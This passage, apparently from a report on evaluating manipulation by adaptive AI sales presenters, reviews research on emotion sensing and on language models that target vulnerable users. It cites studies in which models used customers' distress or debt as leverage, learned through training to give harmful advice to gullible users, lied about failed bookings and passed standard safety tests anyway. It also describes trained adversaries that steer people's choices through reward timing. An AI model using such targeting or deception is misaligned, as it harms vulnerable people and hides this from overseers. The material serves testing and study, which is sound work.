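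For the test on real brains, the researchers measured the response of the amygdala, a region that contributes to emotion, in six new people. They started with 65 photos that should have little effect on the amygdala and generated two versions of each, one to raise its response and one to lower it. The versions meant to raise the response did so significantly compared with the original photos. The versions meant to lower it did so on average, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

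The generated images did no better than ordinary photos that the model had picked for the same purpose. The researchers had prepared every image before the scans, using predictions averaged over the eight earlier participants. The study therefore tested static images designed for a general audience, without personalization or real-time feedback. The images that raised the amygdala response mostly showed faces with strong expressions. These included smiles, so a stronger response didn't necessarily mean that people were afraid, and advertisers can find smiling faces without brain scans.

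None of these image experiments tested whether people changed their beliefs or bought anything.

### What heart rate, pupils and faces reveal

A presenter that adapts to Ana's feelings has to infer them from her body. Researchers have long disagreed about whether each emotion has its own bodily "fingerprint", a pattern that appears with fear, for example, but not with anger or joy.

Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, combined studies of heart rate, sweating and other automatic responses. They found that these responses varied widely between instances of the same emotion and overlapped considerably between different emotions. On the *How Emotions Are Made* web page *Peripheral physiological changes during emotion*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes her laboratory's analysis of 223 studies with nearly 22,000 people. The analysis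 found too much variation to detect a distinctive bodily pattern for any emotion.

Emotions produced in a laboratory may be too mild to leave a clear pattern, so Hoemann, Khan and colleagues followed people through daily life in *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (2020). Participants wore heart sensors for about 14 eight-hour days. When the interval between heartbeats changed sharply while they were still, a phone prompted them to describe their feelings. Each of the 46 people in the analysis had three to eight recurring patterns of heart activity. The patterns did not match emotion words one to one. For example, one person used "tired", "calm", "uncomfortable" and "bored" for moments in all four of their patterns.

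Consumer devices do poorly on stress as well. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji et al., 2025) compared a Garmin watch's stress score with the stress that 781 students reported several times a day over three months. A rise of one standard deviation in reported stress went with a rise of only 0.026 standard deviations in the watch's score. The association varied between students and, by the model's estimate, was negative for about a third of them. The watch did better on sleep, where the corresponding figure was 0.26.

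One explanation is that the heart can respond in much the same way to excitement and distress. Ana's pulse might rise because she dreads another bill or because the food looks delicious. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress measurement in students, describes a study in which the Garmin score was associated with positive moods but not with agitated negative ones. The students' own reports were also imperfect because they came from a single question and most answers were near the bottom of the scale.

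Other results are more favorable to sensors. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that heart rate was more strongly related to self-reported stress than Garmin's stress score was. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* explains that some researchers still maintain that the nervous system produces a distinct pattern for each emotion.

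Pupil size is similarly ambiguous. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis, links pupil dilation mainly to arousal (how activated a person is) rather than to whether the feeling is pleasant. Pupils also respond to light, so a presenter that brightens the screen can change the signal it is reading.

The evidence on faces is more contested. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined studies of six emotions, including happiness, fear and anger. For complete expressions, the average co-occurrence was 0.13, where 1 would mean the predicted face always accompanied the emotion. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that the same data show a substantial association, larger than 76 percent of the combined effects previously reported in personality and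 social psychology.

Both sides could be right, because an association can be strong by the standards of psychology and still be a poor guide to one person. Suppose 20 percent of viewers are worried at a given moment, and 40 percent of the worried viewers frown, compared with 15 percent of the others. The probability that a frowning viewer is worried is

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.40

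A frown doubles the probability that a viewer is worried, from 20 to 40 percent, but a system that labels every frowning viewer as worried will still mislabel 60 percent of them.

A developer who tests software on posed photographs may report much higher accuracy than the software would achieve with real viewers. But Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) found in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* that even posed faces vary. A better test would be to interrupt viewers at random moments, ask how they feel, and compare their answers with the system's estimates.

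### Influence without an accurate reading

A system doesn't have to know why Ana frowned to benefit from the frown. It only needs the frown to predict which line will work better. Suppose 20 percent of viewers frown when they hear the price, and the seller's records show these sales rates:

| Next line | Viewers who frowned | Viewers who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Children's health | 12% | 8% |
| Recipes | 8% | 10% |

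If everyone hears about recipes, 9.6 percent subscribe. If the presenter talks about health to viewers who frown and recipes to the rest, 10.4 percent subscribe. The presenter gains even if the software labels the frowning viewers as worried when most are puzzled or short-sighted, because the health line only has to work better than the recipe line on frowning viewers on average.

With a sham signal, the presenter would talk about health to a random 20 percent of viewers, and 9.44 percent of all viewers would subscribe, compared with 10.4 percent with the real signal. The adaptation effect is the difference, 0.96 percentage points, and a tester could measure it without knowing what anyone felt. This matters because a system that learns from sales might not use emotional labels at all. MindPilot's second experiment was similar in that it used people's ratings as feedback and did not try to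 read emotion from their bodies.

A wrong reading can also increase influence by changing the system's style, as may have happened in *Sensed but Not Told*. Even if a sham signal worked as well as a real one, both groups would have faced a more persuasive system.

A tester should measure how accurately a presenter recognizes emotions separately from how much it influences viewers, because a presenter that recognizes emotions poorly can still do harm, and better recognition may not increase its influence. Wrong labels can also be evidence of how the system works. If the log shows that the presenter quoted the obesity statistic because it had labeled Ana anxious, it was trying to use her anxiety, even if she was only squinting at the screen.

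## Testing whether individual vulnerabilities are exploited

Suppose the sensor log shows that Ana's presenter quotes the obesity statistic mainly to viewers it has labeled anxious, and that these viewers subscribe more often than relaxed ones. This is consistent with exploitation, but anxious parents might buy more meal plans whatever the presenter told them, and the statistic might sell no more plans to them than recipes would. A tester has to find out what anxious viewers would have done if the presenter had not responded to their anxiety.

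### Susceptibility, different treatment and exploitation

People often confuse three findings about vulnerable viewers. *Susceptibility* means the same material influences them more than it influences others. *Different treatment* means the system gives them different material. *Exploitation* means the system's response to their vulnerability increases its influence on them or the harm it does to them.

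The table illustrates these findings with an invented trial. The first figure in each pair is the share of viewers who subscribe after a pitch the system generated for someone without the vulnerability. The second is the share who subscribe after a pitch adapted to the viewers themselves.

| Finding | Do vulnerable viewers get different material? | Vulnerable viewers | Other viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
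| Susceptibility only | No | 30% → 32% | 20% → 22% |
| Different treatment without exploitation | Yes | 30% → 32% | 20% → 22% |
| Exploitation | Yes | 30% → 42% | 20% → 22% |
| Gentler treatment | Yes | 30% → 24% | 20% → 22% |

Vulnerable viewers buy more often than others after every version of the pitch, including the gentler one. A gap in sales between vulnerable viewers and others is therefore poor evidence that the pitch exploits their vulnerability.

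Sales counts can also miss exploitation, because a presenter might sell as many plans to people in debt as to others but steer those in debt from the monthly plan to the yearly one. The tester should therefore also compare how far people's choices depart from the goals they recorded beforehand. This comparison can also show whether gentler treatment does harm, since a system that talks poor customers out of every purchase may deprive them of something they need. A gentle tone is little evidence either way, because a soft voice and a few words of sympathy may sell more plans to a worried parent than pressure would.

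A system that treats everyone alike can harm vulnerable people more than others without exploiting them. For example, a presenter that never detected a viewer's debts could do more harm than one that detected them and suggested a cheaper plan. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. A language model rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for particular users, whose profiles came from people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. Answers that scored about 5 for a generic user scored about 3 for highly vulnerable ones. The researchers did not validate the ratings against human judgments, so the direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its size.

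### Traits, passing states and circumstances

| Kind of vulnerability | Examples | How to measure it before the session |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Low self-esteem, a dislike of effortful thinking | An established questionnaire some days earlier, mixed with questions on other subjects |
| Passing state | Anxiety, tiredness, uncertainty about the topic | A short rating just before the session, repeated on other days to learn what is normal for that person |
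| Circumstance | Debt, unemployment, having nobody to ask for advice | Factual questions, such as whether the person could pay an unexpected $400 bill |

The tester needs these measurements before the session because the pitch can change the answers. If viewers rate their anxiety afterwards, some will count as anxious because the presenter frightened them. Defining the vulnerable group by its response to the pitch would also be circular. For example, Moore and colleagues sorted people by how far their beliefs had moved, so their two groups can't be used to predict who is easy to persuade.

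Viewers can also have several vulnerabilities at once. The professionals who wrote profiles for Kempermann and colleagues considered money, social support, health and access to resources, and a highly vulnerable user had problems in several of these areas. A trial that measures only debt may miss a system that responds to the combination of debt and isolation.

A system can respond only to what it can detect, and a viewer who is deep in debt may look relaxed and never mention money. Other people reveal a great deal even without a camera. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, classes people who discussed self-harm over many exchanges as severely vulnerable, and people whose distress after a romantic rejection disrupted their sleep as moderately vulnerable. For each viewer, the tester should record the vulnerability measured beforehand, which the system never sees,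 separately from the signals of it that reached the system during the session.

### Who is easier to influence

Researchers have not found a reliable profile of people whom AI easily persuades. The most detailed evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In three of the four experiments, participants also completed a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion.

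The questionnaire predicted little within single experiments. When the researchers pooled all three, people who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded. Of the ten traits in the questionnaire, only need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, still predicted resistance after correcting for the number of traits tested. That result was significant for changes in confidence but narrowly missed significance for changed answers. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, so those who had just changed several answers may have described themselves as easier to persuade.

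People who said they knew more about a subject gave more accurate answers at the start, but the assistant persuaded them just as often as it persuaded others. Confidence in the particular answer made more difference. Among people whose first answer was right, a model fitted to the results predicts that the assistant would persuade 82 percent of those who were 50 percent confident and 60 percent of those who were 90 percent confident. The same person can be sure about one question and unsure about the next, so this vulnerability depends on both the person and the topic.

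Being told the right answer after each conversation mattered even more than questionnaire scores, and viewers of a sales pitch rarely get such feedback before they pay. In the third experiment, an assistant that had been wrong in every earlier conversation argued against each participant's most confident answer, which was correct. It persuaded 21 percent of participants who had received feedback and 48 percent of those who had not. That 27-point difference is about seven times the difference associated with one standard deviation on the questionnaire.

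Sabour and colleagues looked for personal characteristics that predicted people's choices in their experiment with assistants that had hidden objectives. In the shopping scenarios, people with lower self-esteem shifted to harmful options more often (p = 0.03). The evidence for unemployment (p = 0.08) and trust in AI (p = 0.09) was weaker. In the emotional scenarios, people with a stronger sense of reciprocity and social norms chose better (p = 0.008). With this many possible predictors, chance could easily produce one or two results as strong as the self-esteem finding. Unemployed people might also choose differently with an honest assistant, so the useful test is whether the difference in choices between the honest and manipulative assistants is larger for unemployed people.

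Other results are null or conflict with these. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested how a chatbot's warmth and its use of personal context affected people's confidence in experts. None of the Big Five personality traits predicted the change. People who knew more about AI trusted the chatbot's competence less, but their knowledge did not predict how much the conversation influenced them. Carrillo and colleagues found that agreeable and extraverted people reported more change, but their study relied on participants' own accounts of what had influenced them.

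Most of these studies can't isolate susceptibility, because a chatbot writes different replies to different people. If people who dislike effortful thinking ask fewer questions, the chatbot may give them simpler arguments, and any difference in persuasion could reflect the arguments as well as their susceptibility. Luguri and Strahilevitz avoided this problem by showing everyone in a group the same screens, so their finding that mild dark patterns worked better on less educated people is stronger evidence of a difference in susceptibility.

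Asif and colleagues argue that susceptibility isn't necessarily a fixed characteristic, because compliance in their experiment changed with the framing of the message. But average compliance could change with framing even if the same people were the most compliant under every framing. A tester could check for this by showing each person several framings on different days and seeing whether each framing ranks people in the same order of compliance.

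For now, testers have little reason to choose vulnerabilities to study based on how well they predict persuasion. Debt is worth including even if people in debt are no easier to persuade, because a bad purchase harms them more.

### Stage one: change only the vulnerability signal

A test for exploitation has two stages. The first, which needs no human viewers, checks whether a sign of vulnerability changes what the system produces. The tester writes pairs of profiles that differ only in that sign and keeps the product, the price and the seller's instructions the same. The tester must run each profile through the system many times, because a generative model can respond differently to the same input.

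Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 language models acting as customer-service assistants. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether to take a $150 airline voucher or a $420 refund. They first asked each model 20 times which option it recommended, and kept the decision only if the model recommended one option clearly more often. The seller's goal was always the other option, so if the model then recommended that option more often, the increase came from the seller's instruction.

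Each customer message then included one of two opposite sentences, such as one saying that money was extremely tight or one saying that it was not an issue. Two language models labeled whether each reply used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept the seller's option. Human annotators largely agreed with those labels.

The measure of targeting is a difference between differences:

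targeting = (v₁ − v₀) − (c₁ − c₀)

Here v is the share of replies that use the situation of vulnerable customers in this way, c is the same share for customers who said the opposite, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the seller's goal. Suppose the goal raises the share from 3 to 18 percent for customers short of money and from 1 to 6 percent for comfortable ones. Targeting is then (18 − 3) − (6 − 1) = 10 percentage points. Subtracting the rates without the goal corrects for any tendency the model already had to mention people's finances.

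The table gives the pooled results for the nine open-source models in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals. In the "goal only" condition, the model was told only to win the customer over to the seller's option. In the "goal and score" condition, it was also offered 100 points for success and told to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

| What the customer disclosed | Goal only | Goal and score | Most common tactics |
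|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6.7 (5.2 to 8.2) | 11.6 (9.7 to 13.6) | Offering emotional relief |
| Money trouble | 10.4 (8.3 to 12.4) | 15.8 (13.5 to 18.2) | Presenting the cost as a saving or investment |
| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 (−4.5 to −2.3) | −8.4 (−9.7 to −7.1) | Flattery, appeals to authority and popularity |
| Nobody to ask | 0.0 (−1.0 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.7 to 0.9) | Offering to be someone to rely on |

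The negative figures for knowledge mean that the models turned customers' expertise against them more often than their ignorance. The figure for people with nobody to ask is zero because the models used their situation about as often as that of people with somebody to ask, but when the models used isolation, they tended to offer themselves as company or support. Testers should therefore compare which tactics a model uses as well as how often it uses them. Adding a third version of each message, with no personal sentence, would also show whether a model was harder on poor customers or easier on rich ones.

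The models varied widely. With the simple goal, the newest Gemini model in the study had targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money trouble. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the seller's option. GPT-5.4-mini was gentler with customers short of money, with a targeting effect of −6.7 points, or −12.0 when scored on success. In one case, it had instructions to sell seat selection for $120 but advised a customer with little money not to pay for it.

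Jiang and colleagues call a reply exploitative if it uses the customer's situation as leverage. They didn't test whether customers followed the advice, so under the definition used here, their result is evidence only of different treatment. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, stage one compares propensity between vulnerable people and others, and measuring efficacy still requires an experiment with people.

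An automatic judge can distort the comparison if it makes more mistakes with one group. In replies from the open-source models, the best classifier Jiang and colleagues trained to recognize these tactics missed 28.6 percent of cases aimed at customers short of money, but only 10.4 percent of cases aimed at financially comfortable customers. Sympathy and leverage use many of the same words. The tester should therefore correct for the judge's errors separately for each group.

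These messages were all single turns of text in which customers stated their situation outright. Ana's presenter has to infer anxiety from a frown, which is a much weaker signal, so its targeting could be weaker too. To build pairs for adaptive video, the tester could have an actor record the same answers in a calm voice and a worried one. If the system writes down its guess about the viewer, the tester could instead change that guess from "relaxed" to "anxious" and keep everything else the same.

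### Models that learned to single people out

The assistants that Jiang and colleagues tested had explicit goals in their instructions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn from ratings alone to single out vulnerable people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on those with especially good or bad ratings.

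In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as a temptation to abuse drugs. Most rewarded sound advice. A minority, whom the paper calls "gameable", gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged what they were tempted to do. Their background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. It gave opposite advice to two users who differed only in these traits. The result also held when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible.

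Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even up to three-quarters of the total, hardly reduced the behavior but made the models look safer on standard tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In a booking task, however, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings but taught it to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 percent gameable users, because such tests seldom include the cues that trigger the behavior.

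The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to identify a small group of users and treat them differently. It provides little evidence about how many such people exist or how they would react, because the researchers decided which simulated users would reward bad advice. They did not use real people because of the cost and possible ethical problems.

A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), explains some of the conditions under which this happens. The researchers trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three settings adapted from the earlier work. Half of the simulated users were gameable, so the study does not test whether the 2 percent result replicates. They scored the harmfulness of replies to gameable users and to other users, and used the gap between the scores as their measure.

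In the therapy setting, larger models had smaller gaps (a correlation of −0.84 between size and gap). Larger models had larger gaps when a general chatbot gave advice about a harmful action the user had not yet tried (+0.81), and also on political questions (+0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues made the advice setting more like the therapy setting one feature at a time. The results approached those of the therapy setting only once the chatbot had the role of a therapist, its instructions described the user as vulnerable, and the users' writing style no longer revealed their vulnerability. Larger models seem to be more careful when a vulnerability is explicit, but also better at detecting and using subtle signs, such as a message that seeks approval.

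Adaptive video mostly gives a presenter subtle signs of a viewer's vulnerabilities, so a test in which customers state their problems outright could make the presenter look safer than it is. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from small, older text models.

Safety training helped in the therapy setting, where two models without it behaved much worse than models of the same size that had it. But one 4-billion-parameter model treated both kinds of user alike for the first half of its training and still ended with a larger gap in how it treated them than smaller models did. Most of the safety benchmarks the researchers checked did not predict which models would develop such a gap. Because a clean result before training doesn't guarantee one afterward, the tester has to repeat stage one after each update if the seller keeps training the presenter on completed sales.

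### Stage two: compare the effect in people

If the paired profiles reveal different treatment, an experiment with people can test whether it matters. The tester measures vulnerability beforehand, then randomly assigns vulnerable viewers and others separately, so that each group has its own adaptive and control arms. The result of interest is

difference = adaptation effect in vulnerable viewers − adaptation effect in other viewers

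A positive difference in influence or harm is consistent with exploitation, and a negative one with gentler treatment. The test should allow for both.

The control pitches should be recordings made for viewers who lack the vulnerability but are otherwise similar. If an anxious viewer gets a recording made for another anxious viewer, both arms may include the obesity statistic, and comparing them won't reveal its effect. In a conversation, the tester can instead replace the signal that reveals the vulnerability and leave the person's words unchanged.

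A positive difference still doesn't prove that the system was responding to the vulnerability, because anxious viewers may also be younger or have less money, and the presenter could be reacting to those traits. A more direct experiment includes only vulnerable viewers and randomly hides the sign of vulnerability from the system for half of them. If hiding it lowers sales or regret, the system's response to that sign caused the difference.

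The tester must also decide in advance how to express the effect. Suppose adaptation raises subscriptions from 40 to 50 percent among vulnerable viewers and from 10 to 15 percent among others. The effect on vulnerable viewers is twice as large in percentage points, but slightly smaller as an odds ratio (1.50 versus 1.59). Percentage points are usually more useful for measuring harm, because they show how many more people are affected.

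### How many people stage two needs

The hypothetical trial of adaptation needed about 4,360 people per arm to detect an overall effect of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Suppose one viewer in five is vulnerable, and adaptation moves vulnerable viewers 2.7 points and other viewers 1.2 points. The overall effect is still 0.2 × 2.7 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.5 points, and the difference between the groups is also 1.5 points.

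That difference is much harder to detect, because each group's effect comes from only part of the sample and the uncertainties add up. If p is the share of viewers who are vulnerable, the required sample grows by a factor of

1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1 / [p(1 − p)]

If one-fifth of viewers are vulnerable (p = 0.2), the factor is 1/0.16 = 6.25, and the trial needs about 27,200 people per arm. Recruiting equal numbers of vulnerable and other viewers lowers the factor to 4 and the required sample to about 17,400 per arm. A trial with the original 4,360 people per arm, one-fifth of them vulnerable, would have about a 20 percent chance of detecting the difference.

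Strong exploitation is easier to detect. If the groups differed by 6 points instead of 1.5, about 1,700 people per arm would be enough, even if only one in five were vulnerable. A null result from a trial of that size rules out only large differences.

Errors in measuring vulnerability further increase the number of people a trial needs. Suppose 70 percent of the people a questionnaire labels vulnerable actually are vulnerable, as are 5 percent of the people it labels not vulnerable. The measured difference between the two groups is then 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 of the true difference, so the trial needs 1/0.65², or about 2.4, times as many people.

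Researchers sometimes report that adaptation had a significant effect in vulnerable viewers but not in others, without testing whether the two effects differ. This is a mistake, because one group can pass the significance threshold and the other narrowly miss it when their effects are nearly equal. Separate tests can also mislead in the other direction if the other group has four times as many people, since a modest effect may be significant there while a larger one among vulnerable viewers is not.

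### Searching through many subgroups

The more groups a tester checks for exploitation, whether by age, income, mood or personality, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If adaptation affects everyone equally, each check at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and 20 independent checks have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one. The chance rises further if the tester tries defining "anxious" as the top half, fifth or tenth of scores and reports whichever gives the largest difference.

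Dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of checks controls false alarms. With 20 checks, each needs a p-value below 0.0025, which nearly doubles the sample required for the same chance of detection. It is usually better to name one or two vulnerabilities and their cutoffs before the trial, using stage one results to choose them. The tester can still explore other groups but should confirm any findings with new participants.

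Tests for named vulnerabilities can miss exploitation, because a system might respond to a combination of habits that no tester would think to name. It could even predict susceptibility from the pattern of a person's choices.

### Ethical limits

Researchers often have the strongest reasons to exclude the people whose risk matters most. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary purchases and excluded people who were ill, so their results can't show how the same assistants would affect someone with severe depression or someone about to lose their home.

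Recruiting equal numbers of vulnerable and other people makes the trial smaller but exposes more vulnerable people to material that may exploit them. In the trial of 27,200 people per arm, about 5,440 vulnerable people would see the adaptive pitch. With equal groups, the arm shrinks to 17,400 people, but about 8,710 of them are vulnerable, which is 60 percent more.

The tester should therefore run stage one first and stop there if the presenter is clearly unfit for use, for example because it tells people in debt that a loan will relieve their stress. In a trial with people, the tester can start with mild vulnerabilities, such as not knowing how subscriptions work, and with purchases that participants can reverse. An independent monitor should see the results by group as they arrive and be able to stop the trial if vulnerable people in the adaptive arm are doing worse. Afterwards, the tester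 should tell participants what the system was trying to sell them and which of their reactions it used, and refund any money they spent.

Informed consent is harder to obtain than usual, because telling people that a presenter may respond to their anxiety can change how they react to the presenter. Testers can warn participants beforehand that some versions may try to influence them in ways they would not like, and let them withdraw their data once they know the details. People in financial trouble may also feel unable to refuse a well-paid study, so a large payment could itself exploit the hardship being studied.

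## Searching for worst cases with simulated viewers

Most of the chatbots in these experiments were told to persuade but could not learn from the results, so their average effect reflects a capable model's first attempt. A seller who trains Ana's presenter on completed sales gives it thousands of attempts, and it can keep whatever works, including tactics nobody would have thought to put in a prompt. The reward model in the *Levers* experiments, which learned from past conversations, was an early step in this direction.

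A tester would have to let a system practice to find out how much further training could go. Practicing on people is too slow and could harm them. Instead, researchers train an adversary against a simulated viewer, a model that stands in for a person, and then try the finished adversary on people in a game with only pennies at stake. If the adversary succeeds, at least that much influence is possible in that game. Failure is weaker evidence, because the adversary may have been badly trained or the simulated viewer too unlike a person.

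### Three games against a trained adversary

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) began with records of people playing ordinary versions of three games. For each game, they trained a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of earlier events, to predict a person's next choice. They froze this network and trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score for each result). The adversary then played against new people recruited online.

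In the first game, people chose between two squares 100 times. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to get people to choose a target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game.

The network learned from 484 people, and the adversary then played against 157 others. Those 157 people chose the target square 70 percent of the time, although both squares carried the same number of rewards.

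The adversary could do this because people never saw whether the square they passed up held a reward. In simulated games, it placed the target's rewards where the player was likely to collect them and the other square's rewards where the player was likely to miss them. It often opened with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player had settled there, it used up the other square's rewards while the player was choosing the target, and rewarded the target only now and then, saving some rewards for later. If the player strayed, it rewarded the target more often for a while. One simulated player tended to go back to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing, so the adversary put the other square's reward on the next turn, when the player was likely to miss it.

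Every reward was real, so a coder looking for false statements or guilt appeals would find nothing. The steering was all in the timing.

The second game tested self-control. On each of 350 turns, players saw either a common signal, such as an orange circle, or a rare one, such as a blue triangle. They had to press the space bar for the common signal and do nothing for the rare one, which appeared on 10 percent of turns. The adversary could change only the order of the signals. It received the turn number and the count of each signal used so far, but no information about the player's responses.

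The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare signals toward the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but still spread them out because a cluster would have kept people alert. The researchers analyzed only people with fewer than 32 errors, a limit that about three-quarters of the original players met. This excludes the people who found the task hardest, who might matter most in a search for worst cases.

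The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units of money, worth a cent each, and could hand over any part of it. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the adversary, as trustee, chose whether to return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. The researchers trained two adversaries with different objectives:

- The MAX adversary tried to earn as much as possible. It made generous repayments at first, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.
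- The FAIR adversary tried to make the two players' total earnings equal. If someone invested 10 units, it typically returned around 30 percent of the tripled sum, which left both players with about 20. With 155 people, the gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with the random trustee or the MAX adversary.

The same method can therefore produce an adversary that exploits people or one that treats them fairly, depending on the score the developer chooses. Early generosity is poor evidence of which one a person is facing, because both adversaries used it to build trust.

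### Did the feedback matter?

The adversaries in the square-choosing and trust games were closed-loop. The network tracked each person's choices, and the adversary used the network's memory as a model of that person. The adversary in the self-control game was open-loop. No game had both kinds, so the study doesn't measure how much feedback helped the adversary. People chose the target 20 points more often than an even split, but that is the effect of the whole reward schedule, including anything that would have worked on everyone.

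A yoked control would be easy to add. The adversary decides in advance what reward each square would give, so researchers could take the 100 pairs of rewards it set for one person and replay them to someone else.

An international competition using the same game allows a partial comparison of fixed schedules with ones that reacted to players, because it accepted both. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the winning entry, an adaptive rule they wrote by hand, in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and broke off the pattern whenever the player tried the other square. Players chose the target 69.8 percent of the time. The two versions of the rule beat the best fixed schedule by roughly 5 points, with 95 percent intervals of 3 to 8 and 2 to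 7. The rule also used a different idea from its rivals, so reacting to players may not explain the whole lead.

Steering also reduced the rewards that players in the competition collected. Among players who faced the winning rule, those who divided their choices most evenly collected 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

A handwritten rule thus did about as well as the trained adversary, although the two faced different groups of people. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) nevertheless conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that schedules based on mathematical models of choice worked best in the competition. The two papers may differ because an earlier version of the organizers' analysis covered only the fixed schedules. It makes sense for testers to include tactics from experienced salespeople and psychologists in the search,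 because training may miss them.

### "Attractor inversion" and a proposed audit

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation of how such adversaries work. It studies a two-choice game and a self-control game using a network of four units, small enough to map how its preferences change after each kind of event. In the model, if a player keeps choosing one square and getting nothing, the player's preference for that square drifts to a certain level, called a fixed point, and stays there. A fixed point is an attractor if nearby preferences move toward it, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

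In the two-choice game, the fixed point for unrewarded choices was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under the adversary. If these values are read as log-odds of choosing the square, the probabilities are 44 and 75 percent. In the model, a manipulated player would keep preferring a square that never gave a reward. In the self-control game, the attractor for the rare signal also changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32, and the one for the common signal split into several unstable points. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary reshapes the whole pattern of a person's responses instead of pushing one choice at a time.

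That conclusion is about models fitted to people's choices, and a new reward schedule could change the fit without changing how people learn. The adversary can safely withhold the target's rewards when a player is already committed to the target, so a missing reward will often be followed by another choice of the target. A network could learn this pattern as if it were a trait of the player. Moving players to an ordinary schedule afterwards would test whether their learning had changed. If it had, the altered model should keep predicting their choices for at least a while.

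The analysis also found that a person's baseline pattern predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36 percent of people who resisted had been nearly indifferent between the options at baseline. The baseline pattern looks far more useful than the persuasion questionnaires, but it leaves 64 percent of the variation between people unexplained. Part of the correlation could be an artifact. If susceptibility means the change from baseline, people whose baseline happened to be low will tend to rise when measured again. Even two unrelated measurements with equal spread would give a correlation of −0.71 between the first measurement and the change. Measuring people in two ordinary sessions would show how much of the −0.60 comes from this effect.

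George and colleagues propose using the method as an audit. The auditor fits the small network to each user's behavior logs, finds the fixed point for one unrewarded option, and flags users whose value has drifted outside the normal range.

This would work outside two simple games only if users repeatedly made the same few choices, with outcomes the auditor could label as rewarded or unrewarded. Swiping through short videos might qualify, but Ana's single decision about a subscription wouldn't. The auditor would also need a normal range from similar people who weren't being steered, which is hard to get if every user of a service sees the adaptive version. And drift would have to come from steering rather than tiredness, a change in taste or a better product. A recommender that learned what Ana liked without steering her might also shift her fixed point.

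False alarms would also outnumber correct flags if steering were rare, as they can when a judge looks for rare cues. If a service steers 1 percent of its users, and the audit catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, only about 14 percent of the audit's flags are correct. Comparing the average drift in randomly assigned groups would be more reliable than judging individuals. A company that knew about the audit could also train its system to keep users within the normal range.

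### How simulated results differ from real ones

In the square-choosing task, the adversary got its own simulated players to choose the target 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for people. Relative to an even 50 percent split, the effect on people was about three-quarters of the effect in simulation. The adversaries in the trust game also did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

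Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those whose choices trained the network. They also point to extrapolation error. The network learned from ordinary games, but an adversary steers play into situations that seldom arise in them, where the network's predictions are less reliable. Training rewards the adversary for exploiting prediction errors that raise its score. The researchers then compared adversaries from 18 training setups at several stages and kept the one with the highest simulated score, which could favor such errors further.

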